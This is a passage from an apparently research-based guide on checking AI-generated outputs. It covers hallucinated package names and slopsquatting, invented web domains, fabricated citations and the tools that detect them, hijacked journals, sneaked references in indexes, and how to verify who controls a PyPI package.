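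| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because nearly a third of its answers contained no code to check. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out. All five models invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript, and more for model-written prompts than for Stack Overflow questions.

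These rates are about a fifth lower than those from an earlier analysis of the same answers. That analysis used lists of package names from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and counted correct import names as hallucinations. Import names accounted for the largest correction for every model. A company whose checker had the same faults could expect about one in five of its alarms to be false.

The corrections also complicate the comparison with 2024. The five models look slightly better than the 2024 commercial average, but Spracklen and colleagues' figures may include some of the same errors. If so, commercial models have improved less than it appears, or not at all. Stronger models have come out since April, and Churilov did not test agents that search a registry before they answer. Such agents could invent far fewer names.

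For slopsquatting, an attacker needs to predict which names a model will invent, and many are predictable. Nesbitt notes that 43% of the invented names in the 2024 study came up consistently when the researchers repeated a prompt. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of them are a single character away from a real package's name, so a person reading quickly could easily mistake them for the real one.

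Shared training data probably explains part of the overlap, since tutorials often call a package by an informal name. Models also extend naming conventions too far. Four of the 104 names refer to parts of the Ember web framework that developers can import but cannot install separately. Outsiders cannot register those four because their prefix belongs to the Ember organisation.

The word "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation in April 2025 between Nesbitt and Seth Larson about the logs of failed requests that registries keep. These logs show which missing packages people try to install. This information would help defenders find the invented names that matter most, but it would help an attacker just as much.

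### Why existence is weak evidence of safety

Churilov also found that after about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package, and the publisher of a third described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders who registered them to keep attackers from using the names.

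Suppose a company's developers receive answers that mention packages 10,000 times. At the rates in the table, 363 to 502 of those mentions are of packages that do not exist, and trying to install them fails. Six months later, roughly 4 to 6 of these invented mentions would lead to a real package, assuming that models mention the registered names as often, on average, as the unregistered ones. An existence check at that point would still reject about 99% of the invented names, but those would have failed to install anyway. Only the 4 to 6 that passed the check could run code from whoever registered the name.

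The assumption could easily be wrong. On average, the five models mentioned each of the 104 shared names 26 times and each of the other invented names fewer than twice. An attacker who registered a typical shared name would reach about 15 times as many users as one who chose an unshared name at random. There is little sign so far that attackers are doing this, since only one of the 104 names had a new owner after six months, and that was the empty package.

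The registrations also give some evidence about whether publishing invented names is dangerous. Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake in April 2026 and stayed public until November. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case. This is mildly reassuring, but the main comparison was small and could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

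At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed. Thirteen of these were on npm, which replaces malware with a harmless placeholder, so a simple lookup still finds the name. A better lookup also searches OSV, a public database that includes records of malicious packages, and blocks any name with such a record.

Spracklen and colleagues point out that registries do not guarantee that their packages are safe, so a package that exists still needs the later checks. If the package does not exist, the reviewer should remove its name from the code altogether. A requirements file that still lists the name in six months will install whatever somebody has registered under it by then.

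### Looking up a web address

An invented web address is most open to attackers when the domain itself is invented, because anyone can register it cheaply. If the model invents only the path, the part after the domain, the request goes to the real organisation's server, which returns an error. If it invents a subdomain, such as "billing" in front of a bank's real domain, normally only the bank can create it. The reviewer should therefore extract the domain and look up its registration record. Loading the page is riskier and less informative, because a registered domain may have no website yet.

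*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how common each kind is. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, cheap models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Of these, 809,455 were dead. The models had invented only the path in 49.7% of the dead addresses, a subdomain in 39.5%, and the whole domain in 10.8%, or about 87,630. So about 4% of all the addresses had a domain that anyone could register.

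These figures do not describe everyday use. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. For example, when asked for the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace, a model supplied an address. Unit 42 also left out every answer in which the model gave no address. Its headline total of about 250,000 unregistered domains is also unreliable, because its own breakdown lists only 87,630 addresses with an invented domain, and only those could involve an unregistered one.

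In 2025, the security company Netcraft used plainer questions for *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. It asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, with prompts such as "I lost my bookmark." The answers contained 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. An existence check would have caught only some of those 28, because parked domains are registered.

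Netcraft's count does not support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. It counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gave a bank's real address nine times and a wrong one once, Netcraft would count one right domain and one wrong one. The share of wrong answers was probably well below a third, though Netcraft found that smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands.

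Attackers register domains that models invent. In March 2026, both of Unit 42's models produced addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled a postal service's marketplace. Somebody registered it 23 days later and put up a phishing site. In another case the gap was 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app. Unit 42 treats these cases as evidence that attackers exploit hallucinations, but a phisher can come up with a brand's name plus "login" or "app" without a model. Unit 42 does not describe any victim who reached one of these sites through a model, or give the share of its watched domains that attackers later registered. The cases show that a domain can be unregistered when a reviewer checks it and malicious a few weeks later.

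Other harmful addresses would pass an existence check from the start. One domain in Unit 42's list imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, and an attacker had registered it 11 months before the models produced it. Netcraft found that when asked for the Wells Fargo login page, the AI search engine Perplexity ranked a fake page hosted on Google Sites above the real one. The fake page's domain belonged to Google, which lets anyone publish pages there.

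### Looking up a reference

References are harder to look up than packages because no single registry covers them all and titles are not unique. A checker has to search several databases and decide how close a match must be.

*HalluCitation Matters* used a simple version of this check. Its three authors extracted about 742,000 references from 17,842 papers at the computational linguistics conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. They kept the references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences and compared each title, *s*, with the titles *t* in several databases, using the score

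similarity(*s*, *t*) = 1 − *d*(*s*, *t*) / max(|*s*|, |*t*|),

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and the vertical bars stand for length. If no title in the databases scored 0.9 or more, they flagged the reference. A 60-character title could therefore contain six wrong characters and still match.

This flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper, and confirmed at least one in 295 papers.

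| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5.5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14.4%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (40.7%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (76.6%) |

The researchers could confirm an invented reference in only one in ten flagged papers. Errors in reading the PDF files caused many of the flags. Papers with more flags are worth checking first, but checking only the 168 papers with three or more flags would find just a third of the affected papers.

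The share of papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.70% at EMNLP 2025. These figures are minimums because the check covered only some of the references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

RefChecker, a free tool, adds more tests and a web search. Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, describes how it works. The tool extracts the references from a paper, preferably with a language model because reference lists vary so much in format. It then looks each one up in five databases: Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology. Fixed rules decide which references need a closer look, without any use of a language model. RefChecker flags a reference if

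- none of the databases has it
- it lists three or more authors and fewer than 60% of them match
- its DOI or arXiv number leads to a different paper
- its web link is broken or leads to a different paper.

A wrong year or a slightly different venue is not enough to flag a reference. A language model then searches the web for each flagged reference's exact title, authors and venue, and rates the reference as likely, uncertain or unlikely to be invented.

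The author rule catches references that a title search alone would pass. In the benchmark reference from GPTZero's ICLR scan, only three of the ten authors were right, so RefChecker would flag it. The web search can then confirm that a work is real when the databases lack it. In one sample report, the tool flags a reference to a famous image-recognition paper for errors including the lead author's first name, but rates the reference as unlikely to be invented.

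Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran RefChecker on accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security. They counted as failures only works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. Usually less than 1% of references failed, but about one in twenty of the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers contained at least two likely invented references. Some award-winning papers had such references too. Scanning one conference cost about $0.04 per paper, so scanning all 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost a little over $200.

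One in twenty is much higher than GPTZero's figure of about 1% for the same NeurIPS conference, and higher than the 1.61% that Xu and colleagues found across eight conferences in 2025. The difference is larger than it looks, because the one in twenty covers only papers with two or more references that were likely invented. Different definitions probably explain some of the difference. Russinovich and colleagues count a reference to a real paper as invented if enough of the authors' names are wrong. They also count references that are "likely" inventions, while people confirmed the ones in GPTZero's list. The one-in-twenty figure is best read as the share of papers that somebody should check before publication.

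### When the checker is wrong

A faulty checker can report far more invented references than the papers contain. In January 2026, the first version of a study of 50 survey papers on language models reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced. İlter withdrew that result in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The first version had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined real DOIs to the text after them, so the DOIs didn't work. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it had classed as untraceable turned out to be invented.

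For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files and, like Churilov, never counted a failed lookup as proof that something doesn't exist. Of 9,012 references, 13 (0.14%) were invented, 11 of them in two papers. İlter was the only person who judged the doubtful cases, with help from Claude, but published the verdict on each reference so that others can check it.

Most of the 13 would be hard for any automatic check to catch. Nine mixed details of a real paper with false ones. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reviewer who followed the number would find a paper on the right subject. The first automatic pass flagged 49 references as possible inventions, including only 5 of the 13. The other eight resembled real titles closely enough to count as partial matches. A later comparison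 of author names caught two of the nine mixed references, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

Work in other fields also suggests that most unmatched references have innocent explanations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked papers on computing education and found that most of the suspicious references were real works cited with errors or variations in their details. Thirty were made up, and these appeared in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

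Asking a language model to judge a reference can be worse than searching a database for it. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 detect many fakes but also flag nearly half of real citations as fake. The article describes CiteAudit, an open tool that searches databases and the web and reaches 97.2% accuracy.

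Even that accuracy produces many false alarms when invented references are rare. Suppose CiteAudit is right 97.2% of the time for both real and invented references. Among 10,000 references with İlter's rate of 0.14%, it would flag nearly all of the 14 invented ones but also about 280 real ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. The flags are still useful, because a person can check about 290 references much faster than 10,000. But it would be unfair to reject a paper because of an unchecked flag.

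### Invented papers that appear in search results

A reference can also pass an existence check when the work was never written. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and marks them with the word "citation" in brackets. Most of these works are real, such as old books that are not online. But if enough authors cite an invented paper, it can get the same kind of entry.

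*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes an entry like this for a nonexistent paper with 43 citations. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), the journal editor Ben Williamson reports receiving a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper attributed to Williamson that Williamson never wrote. A Google search turned up the same title in a different journal, with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. The two have written together, but not that paper. A reviewer who knew their work and searched for the title would have had two reasons to believe it was real.

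*HalluCitation Matters* reports a similar case from computer science. Google Scholar listed a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, and the researchers found nothing with a similar title, but more than one later paper cites it. Authors who copy a reference from Google Scholar can therefore cite a made-up paper without having used AI themselves.

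This problem is older than chatbots. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes how the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg tried to find an article called "The art of writing a scientific article". Neither the article nor its journal existed, but the article had almost 400 citations in Web of Science.

Models may make such cases more common by inventing the same reference repeatedly. An analysis of the Williamson reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, concludes that such inventions are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Similarly, all five of Churilov's models invented the same package names. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), Xu and colleagues found the same invented reference in 16 independent papers.

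Publication does little to stop invented references from spreading. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 of them in 2025. The study also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Its estimate may be too low, because it counts a title missing from its main databases as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. That rule is reasonable for obscure but genuine works, but it would also accept invented ones that have already spread.

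Only individual cases show that invented references can have entries in search indexes, and nobody seems to have measured what share do. Still, these cases show that a Google Scholar entry doesn't prove a paper exists. A title can appear there because somebody mentioned it, whereas a name appears on PyPI only after somebody registers it. A reviewer should look for the work itself on the publisher's site, on arXiv or in the conference proceedings, and compare its title and authors with those in the reference. If an article appears only in other papers' reference lists, its existence is unknown, and the reviewer should ask whoever cited it for a copy.

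## Hijacked journals and corrupted indexes

Looking for an article on the publisher's site helps only if the site belongs to the publisher. A hijacked journal is a working website that uses a real journal's title and ISSN (the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical) and has articles anyone can open. Its operators charge authors a fee and publish within days, without peer review. Anna Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* dates the first documented case to around 2011 and puts the total since 2012 at more than 400. Abalkina, a researcher at Freie Universität Berlin, found many of them.

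A citation to one of these articles passes a check that the article exists, but nobody has peer-reviewed the article, and its listed authors may not have written it. In a study Abalkina described to Retraction Watch, 66% of the sampled papers from hijacked journals contained plagiarism.

### Two ways to take over a journal

One way to hijack a journal is to build a second website for it and present that site as the real one. This works best when the genuine journal is hard to find online. *Detecting a network of hijacked journals by its archive* (Abalkina, 2021) found clones of Indian journals that appear only in print, of journals in languages other than English, and of titles that no longer exist. The Journal of Interdisciplinary Cycle Research changed its name in 1994, and a clone was still using the old name and ISSN in 2020. Another clone took the name of the Russian literary magazine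 Novyi Mir and accepted papers from any discipline.

The other method is to wait until a journal's web domain expires and then register it. Abalkina describes how this happened to the Russian Law Journal in *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*. The journal stopped publishing in 2021, and its domain lapsed at the end of 2022. By January 2023, an imitation had appeared at the old address. Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science, still linked to that address from its public list of journals, so anyone who followed the link arrived at the fake. By May 2023, Web of Science contained 59 papers under the journal's name from 2022 and 2023. Abalkina suspects all 59, because the genuine journal had already closed. The fake went on to accept hundreds of papers in different disciplines.

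Few journals lose their domains this way. Plagiarism Today's *How to Steal an Entire Academic Journal* reports on a 2015 survey in which the journalist John Bohannon checked about 12,000 indexed journals and found 24 whose domains someone else had recently taken. Most had gone to ordinary domain traders, but two already led to working imitation journals. Bohannon then bought an expired journal domain to show how easy it was.

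Some hijackers target journals whose domains have not lapsed. In 2020, fraudsters broke into the website of the journal Talent Development and Excellence and also set up a clone.

### What the ordinary checks return

| Check | Cloned website | Lapsed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the journal's title exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the ISSN valid? | Usually, because the hijacker copied it | Usually, because the hijacker copied it |
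| Does an index list the journal? | Often, because hijackers prefer indexed journals | Often, for the same reason |
| Does the index link to the site with the article? | Normally not, but some indexes have linked to clones | Yes, until the index corrects its link |
| Does the article's page match the citation? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the DOI work? | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A reviewer checking a citation to a 2023 article in the Russian Law Journal would have found a real title, a valid ISSN, an entry on Clarivate's list and a matching web address. The first three are correct, but they belong to the genuine journal and don't show that the article came from it. The journal closed in 2021, which shows that the article did not, but the citation doesn't mention the closure. A citation to a 2019 article in the same journal would be sound, although a link to the old address would now lead to the fake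 journal.

The address is usually the best clue that a journal is a clone, but it can be easy to miss. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025) describes a clone of the Journal of Academic Ethics whose address imitated the one for a Spanish research council's journal portal. The fake address had a hyphen between "revistas" and "csic" where the real one has a dot.

Hijackers used to avoid journals from the largest publishers, whose websites are well known and hard to copy convincingly. Retraction Watch's *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature, and other major publishers* (2024), also by Abalkina, describes how a company called Springer Global Publications, which has no connection to Springer Nature, cloned 13 journals from major publishers and societies. The pages looked almost identical to the originals, down to the cookie pop-ups. Eight of the 13 were Elsevier journals,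 and their clones were on the domain sciencedirects, one letter longer than the real one.

The company had also joined Crossref, the organisation through which most publishers register DOIs, and obtained working DOIs for its articles. A reviewer who followed one would have reached a page with the expected title and authors in the publisher's familiar design. Comparing the page with the citation, which catches a working link to the wrong paper, would not have revealed a problem. The one clue in the citation was the DOI's prefix (the digits before the slash), which belonged to Springer Global Publications. Few readers would recognise a publisher's prefix, but they can look up who registered a DOI in Crossref's records.

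Retraction Watch (2024) reported about a week later that Crossref had suspended the company's membership. The company had said that it published no journals and did not "create, review, or manage the content" behind its DOIs. Crossref permanently revoked the membership in February 2025, citing "fraudulent use of identifiers and metadata". The response was fast, since the sciencedirects domain was only about ten weeks old when Abalkina's article appeared, but it began with a tip from the head of PSIref, a platform that collects publication data, not with a routine check by Crossref or the publishers.

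### How fake papers entered trusted indexes

*Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (Abalkina, 2024) used known lists of hijacked journals to find 67 that had got into Scopus, Elsevier's index, since 2013. Scopus had indexed papers from the fake journal under the real one's name in 33 cases, linked the journal's profile to the fake website in 23, and done both in 11. In September 2023, 41 of the 67 were still corrupting the records of genuine journals. In a conference talk on the same study, Abalkina (2024) reported that nine were left in May 2024, though more hijacked journals had turned up since the count.

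The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* compares the 67 hijacked journals with the more than 27,000 active journals in Scopus, a ratio of about one in 400. A Scopus listing is therefore still good evidence that a journal is real, but it is weaker evidence about a particular paper, because hijackers can publish far more than the small journals they imitate. According to Retraction Watch's *The case of the stolen journal* (2020), Scopus indexed 462 articles from Talent Development and Excellence in the first half of 2020, more than in all previous years since 2009 combined. The figure of 67 is also a minimum, since Abalkina could count only journals already identified as hijacked.

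Scopus removed the fake papers slowly and inconsistently. Al-Amr (2020), in *How did content from a hijacked journal end up*, describes reporting a fake article in the Transylvanian Review. Scopus removed it within days but left many others from 2017 and earlier, apparently because staff were deleting whole years instead of checking each article. In 2021, Abalkina set up a Scopus alert for the Hong Kong Journal of Social Sciences, which was already known to be hijacked. The alert later picked up about a dozen new papers, all from the hijackers, and the journal's Scopus profile probably contained more than 55 (Retraction Watch, *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*, and Abalkina's other posts there).

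In December 2023, Elsevier deleted the homepage links of every journal in Scopus. This stopped Scopus from sending readers to fake sites, but it also removed an easy way to find the genuine ones and left fake papers in the index. Thomas Jefferson University's *Scopus Addresses Hijacked Journal Sites* advises readers to reach a journal through the links beside individual articles, which use DOIs. Those links can lead to the wrong site too, because hijackers can register their own DOIs and an older article's DOI may still point to a domain its publisher has lost.

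Abalkina found that hijacked journals kept getting into Scopus after the links were gone. In July 2024, Scopus also indexed Science of Law, which had an invented editorial board and a sham archive but does not seem to have copied a real journal. Its three listed editors did not appear in the directories of the universities where they supposedly worked. Elsevier agreed to remove the journal after Retraction Watch asked about it. Elsevier explains in *20 years of Scopus* that an independent board of researchers reviews every title suggested for the index and looks out for hijacked journals. Looking up the three editors would have raised doubts, so the board seems to have skipped a quick check, much as peer reviewers do with references.

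Errors in one index spread to others. The World Health Organization built a library of more than 318,000 papers on COVID-19 from sources that included Scopus and Web of Science. Pesquisa FAPESP's *COVID-19 studies in “hijacked” journals* reports that Abalkina found 383 articles from three hijacked journals in the library. One of these journals used the name of Linguistica Antverpiensia, a translation studies journal. The 383 articles are about 0.1% of the library, but a health researcher who found one there would reasonably have assumed it had been peer reviewed. A reviewer who finds the same paper in Scopus and the WHO library does not have two independent confirmations, because the library may have taken it from Scopus.

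Citations spread the papers further. *Improper legitimization of hijacked journals through citations* (2022) searched the Dimensions database for papers that cited any of 12 hijacked journals, counting only papers in journals that a Norwegian register recognises. The researchers had to check each result by hand, because a citation to the fake journal gives the same journal name as a citation to the real one. According to *Peer Review Congress 2022* (2022), established journals published an average of two papers a day with these citations between January 2021 and January 2022, or roughly 800 in all. Their peer reviewers had let the citations through. The search covered only 12 of the more than 200 hijacked journals known at the time.

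None of these studies measured how often AI models cite hijacked journals, but models could easily come across them. Google Scholar indexes hijacked journals, genuine papers cite them, and Abalkina warns that the journals' sites often appear among the top search results because their operators promote them. A model that searches the web for a source could find a hijacked journal the way a student would, and the resulting citation would look normal.

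### How investigators find hijacked journals

Abalkina's 2021 study began with a clone of Waffen- und Kostümkunde, a German journal. The clone's domain record dated from January 2020, but its archive went back to 2014. Abalkina suspected that the older issues were fake and wrote to ten authors listed in them. Two replied, and neither had submitted a paper to the journal. The hijackers had copied the articles from elsewhere to make the journal look established. If other hijackers had used the same articles, searching for the articles' titles would lead to their journals too.

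The search worked as follows:

1. A script copied the article titles, and often the authors' names, from the archive of a known hijacked journal.
2. Another script searched Google for each one and saved the first ten addresses.
3. Abalkina sorted the addresses and inspected the sites that came up many times.
4. Each newly found hijacked journal supplied more titles to search for, until no new journals turned up.

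In 57,051 searches, Abalkina found 62 web addresses that imitated 57 journals. On average, each was linked to about 34 others through shared articles, so most of them probably had the same organisers. Abalkina also found two clones before they opened, one of which, under the name Drewno Journal, already had a fake archive.

Searching for duplicates depends on hijackers filling their archives with old articles, which they did because writing new ones cost too much. A language model can now write new articles for almost nothing, and Abalkina reports in *Journal hijacking* that some fake archives already contain AI-generated articles, which a search for duplicates will not find. The search may also miss a clone that uses the genuine journal's own papers. According to Retraction Watch, the fake Hong Kong Journal of Social Sciences had such papers in its archive.

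Investigators therefore also look for other signs. Retraction Watch lists several, including website templates that hijacked journals share and sudden jumps in the number of indexed papers. Off-topic articles are another, since hijackers accept papers on any subject. Retraction Watch's *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world’s leading databases* (2021) describes an article in the Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology about Soviet resistance to the German invasion of 1941. The Annals was one of the three hijacked journals that later turned up in the WHO's library.

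A recent domain registration is suspicious if the journal claims a long history. WHOIS, a public lookup service for domains, gives the registration date and sometimes the owner. In Abalkina's 2021 study, about half of the clones' domains were registered or updated in 2020, nine of them on 8 January. But this check can fail when a hijacker buys a lapsed domain. The fake Cithara journal's domain was registered in 1995, and only an update in January 2020 suggested a change of owner.

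The reviewer can also compare the genuine journal's publisher, as listed in the ISSN Portal (the international register of ISSNs), with whoever registered the article's DOI, as shown in Crossref's records. If they differ, the article may come from a hijacker, though the journal may also have been sold, for example. Some hijackers invent DOIs instead of registering them. Real DOIs begin with 10, but invented ones may begin with 12, 16 or 20. The ISSN Portal can also be wrong. It listed the website of a "TAGA Journal of Graphic Technology" as the official site of the TAGA Journal. Abalkina could not find a legitimate publisher for that site, and its registrant had the same contact details as several hijacked journals.

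These signs require different amounts of information:

| Sign | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The DOI is malformed or not registered | The citation and a DOI lookup |
| Somebody other than the journal's publisher registered the DOI | The citation, Crossref and the ISSN Portal |
| The article is outside the journal's subject | The citation for one odd article, but the journal's contents for a pattern |
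| The domain is new or has an anonymous owner | The journal's web address and WHOIS |
| The number of indexed papers jumps suddenly | Several years of index records |
| The archive repeats articles from other journals | The archive and many web searches |
| The website uses the same template as known fakes | The website and a collection of known fakes |

A reviewer can check only the first two from the citation and a quick lookup, and neither helps if the reference has no DOI. The last three require knowing the journal's history or contents.

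A single off-topic title is weak evidence of hijacking. *This is a screenshot of the paper in Scopus* examines the record of an article from a clone of the Baltic Journal of Law and Politics. It treats the article's title, on the American judicial system, as a red flag for not matching the journal's name, but a law journal could easily publish such an article. The other red flag in the record, an unregistered DOI, is much stronger evidence, and Scopus could have detected it automatically.

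### What a list of known fakes can do

The practical tool for most reviewers is the Retraction Watch Hijacked Journal Checker, a free spreadsheet that Abalkina maintains with Retraction Watch. It had slightly more than 100 entries at its launch in May 2022, 380 on 12 October 2025, and more than 400 by the end of that year. Abalkina estimates that 70 to 80 hijacked journals appear each year. The list has grown by slightly more than 80 entries a year, but some of these are old cases reported late.

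The Checker lists both the title and the web address of each fake, and the address matters more. A reviewer who searched only for the title *Fuel* would find an entry for the clone and might reject a sound article from the genuine journal. If a hijacker has taken over a journal's lapsed domain, even the address is ambiguous, since articles from before the takeover may be genuine. The reviewer must then compare the article's date with the date of the hijacking.

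The Checker can list a hijacked journal only after someone has noticed and reported it. Until then, a search finds nothing, just as it would for a genuine journal. Hijackers can profit from even a short delay. Abalkina estimates that a hijacked journal with papers in Scopus can earn more than $1 million within several months. After exposure, its operators often move to a new web address, sometimes with the same title. The Seybold Journal has had five clones. The Checker keeps entries for dead websites, which helps to explain odd citations later.

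A hijacked journal's website can stay online after it is added to the list. Springer Nature's lawyers quickly closed the clone of the Journal of Academic Ethics, but a clone of Elsevier's Journal of Informetrics was still running after Abalkina told the publisher about it. Many of the sites' owners are anonymous, and domain registrars often refuse to act without a court order.

Impersonation continued in 2026, and not only of journals. In October, Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) reported that an agency called Springer Journals Online was offering to sell researchers authorship of papers. The agency's website went offline four days later, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Springer’ agency website offering authorship for sale goes down* (2026). In November, *Fake Academic Journals Publish AI-Generated Papers Under Professors’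 Names* (LaChance, 2026) relayed a report that fake journals had put the names of real academics on AI-generated papers. This second-hand blog post is weak evidence, but if it is right, an author search could also mislead a reviewer, because the named person would exist and work in the right field. The surest check would be to ask that person.

Even a publisher's real domain can briefly lead to the wrong place. Zorz (2026) reports in *Brief hijack makes Elsevier domains redirect to LAPSUS$ "Chapter II" page* that in September three Elsevier domains sent visitors to a page naming a hacking group. The page was a boast that would not have fooled a reader, but an automated check that tested only whether the link worked might have accepted it.

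### References that exist only in the index

Hijackers add false papers to an index, but a publisher can also add false citations to the record of a genuine paper. Besançon, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov call these *sneaked references*, references that appear in a paper's index record but not in the paper itself. When a publisher registers a DOI, it usually sends Crossref the paper's reference list, and other databases use that list to count citations. Crossref does not check the list against the paper, and states in its documentation that "we don't curate or clean up the metadata in any way".

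*Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) begins with an article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Google Scholar showed no citations. Most of the 107 came from three journals of the Indian publisher Technoscience Academy, and the papers that supposedly cited the article did not mention it.

The researchers then compared the number of references in each of the three journals' papers with the number at Crossref. For a paper *p*, they calculated

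surplus(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − *S*(*p*),

where *R* is the number of references in the database and *S* is the number in the paper. Of 3,506 papers, 230 had a surplus. Together they had 5,978 extra references, about 9% of all the references registered for the three journals.

Counting references can miss sneaked ones when genuine ones are also missing. One paper had 7 references, but Crossref listed 47 and Dimensions listed 13. None of the 13 at Dimensions were in the paper, so all were false, but the surplus was only 6. Besançon and colleagues therefore call their total a lower bound. It is not a lower bound on deliberate fraud, though, because it also includes careless duplicates, such as a list of 150 references that the publisher registered twice.

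Duplicates cannot explain who benefited, however. Two researchers gained 3,103 and 1,564 citations, and two journals that earlier work had identified as hijacked gained 537 and 428. Extra citations make such journals look more established. Abalkina had left one of the two, the International Journal of Advanced Science and Technology, out of the 2021 study because it was impossible to tell the genuine publisher from the clone.

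A much larger case followed in July 2024, when somebody noticed that a three-month-old article in the International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology had 237 citations. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) reports 80,205 sneaked references in the records of 2,782 of the journal's papers, all citing the same journal. One paper had gained 6,059 false citations. The databases had filtered out some of these, but OpenAlex still listed about 1,800 citations for the paper and Dimensions about 1,700.

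The researchers could not tell from the data alone whether this was fraud or a technical fault. In another journal, every paper had exactly 155 registered references, probably because someone had repeatedly pasted a new list over an old one. In the larger case, Crossref asked the publisher for an explanation in November 2024, concluded from the replies that the manipulation was deliberate, and began to revoke the publisher's membership. The journal's name is not on Crossref's list of revoked members, but the publisher may be a member under a different name.

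The most reliable way to find sneaked references was to search the full text of each paper for every reference in its Crossref record. This is practical for one journal but hard to do for the whole literature. For 47 million articles, the researchers compared only the number of references in each article with the number in its Crossref record, and found about 4.2 million mismatches. Many were false alarms, partly because their software did not read references in supplementary files. The total number of sneaked references is therefore unknown.

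A reviewer should give little weight to a high citation count, especially for a recent paper in an obscure journal. Opening a few of the papers that supposedly cite it takes several minutes and would have exposed both cases. OpenAlex and Dimensions take data from Crossref, so a false entry in Crossref can appear in all three. RefChecker searches both Crossref and OpenAlex, and a match in both may come from a single unchecked submission by one publisher.

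## Checking who controls a package, domain or tool

PyPI has the same weakness as Crossref, because publishers write much of what it displays. Anyone can upload a package, credit it to a famous company and link to that company's GitHub repository. To find out who controls the package, a reviewer has to separate the facts PyPI recorded from the claims the publisher typed in.

According to PyPI's *Project Metadata* documentation, the "Maintainers" heading on a package's page lists the PyPI accounts that have a role in the project, which PyPI takes from its own records. The "Credits" heading shows names exactly as the publisher wrote them. The two are easy to confuse because publishers enter the credited names in fields called "authors" and "maintainers".

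PyPI also supplies the upload dates. A package described as having a long history but first uploaded last month is suspicious. An early date is less informative because attackers sometimes take over established packages.

PyPI marks a package's GitHub link as verified only if the package came from that repository through a system called trusted publishing. A link without the mark may be *star-jacking*, in which a package links to a popular, unrelated repository so that the repository's stars appear to be its own. Larson, who works at the Python Software Foundation, notes that trusted publishing can prevent this by tying a package to its real source. The reviewer should check which link has the mark, since PyPI also marks a package's links to its own PyPI page as verified. PyPI checks each link only once, at upload, so the mark stays even if somebody else later takes over the repository. By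 contrast, npm looks for the linked repository whenever someone views a package's provenance and shows an error if it has disappeared, according to GitHub (2023), which owns npm.

The most useful check is to start from the genuine project's website or repository and look for the package named in its install instructions. A link from the package to the project is weaker evidence, because any publisher can add one, while normally only the project's own team can add a link from the project to the package. In the wallet theft, this check would have exposed the fake API, because Pump.fun had no official API to link to.

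Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe two PyPI packages called slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2. Both were unofficial, since Slack had no official MCP server when they wrote, but the install command didn't show this. An unofficial package may still be good, but the reviewer has to assess its actual publisher and can't rely on Slack's reputation.

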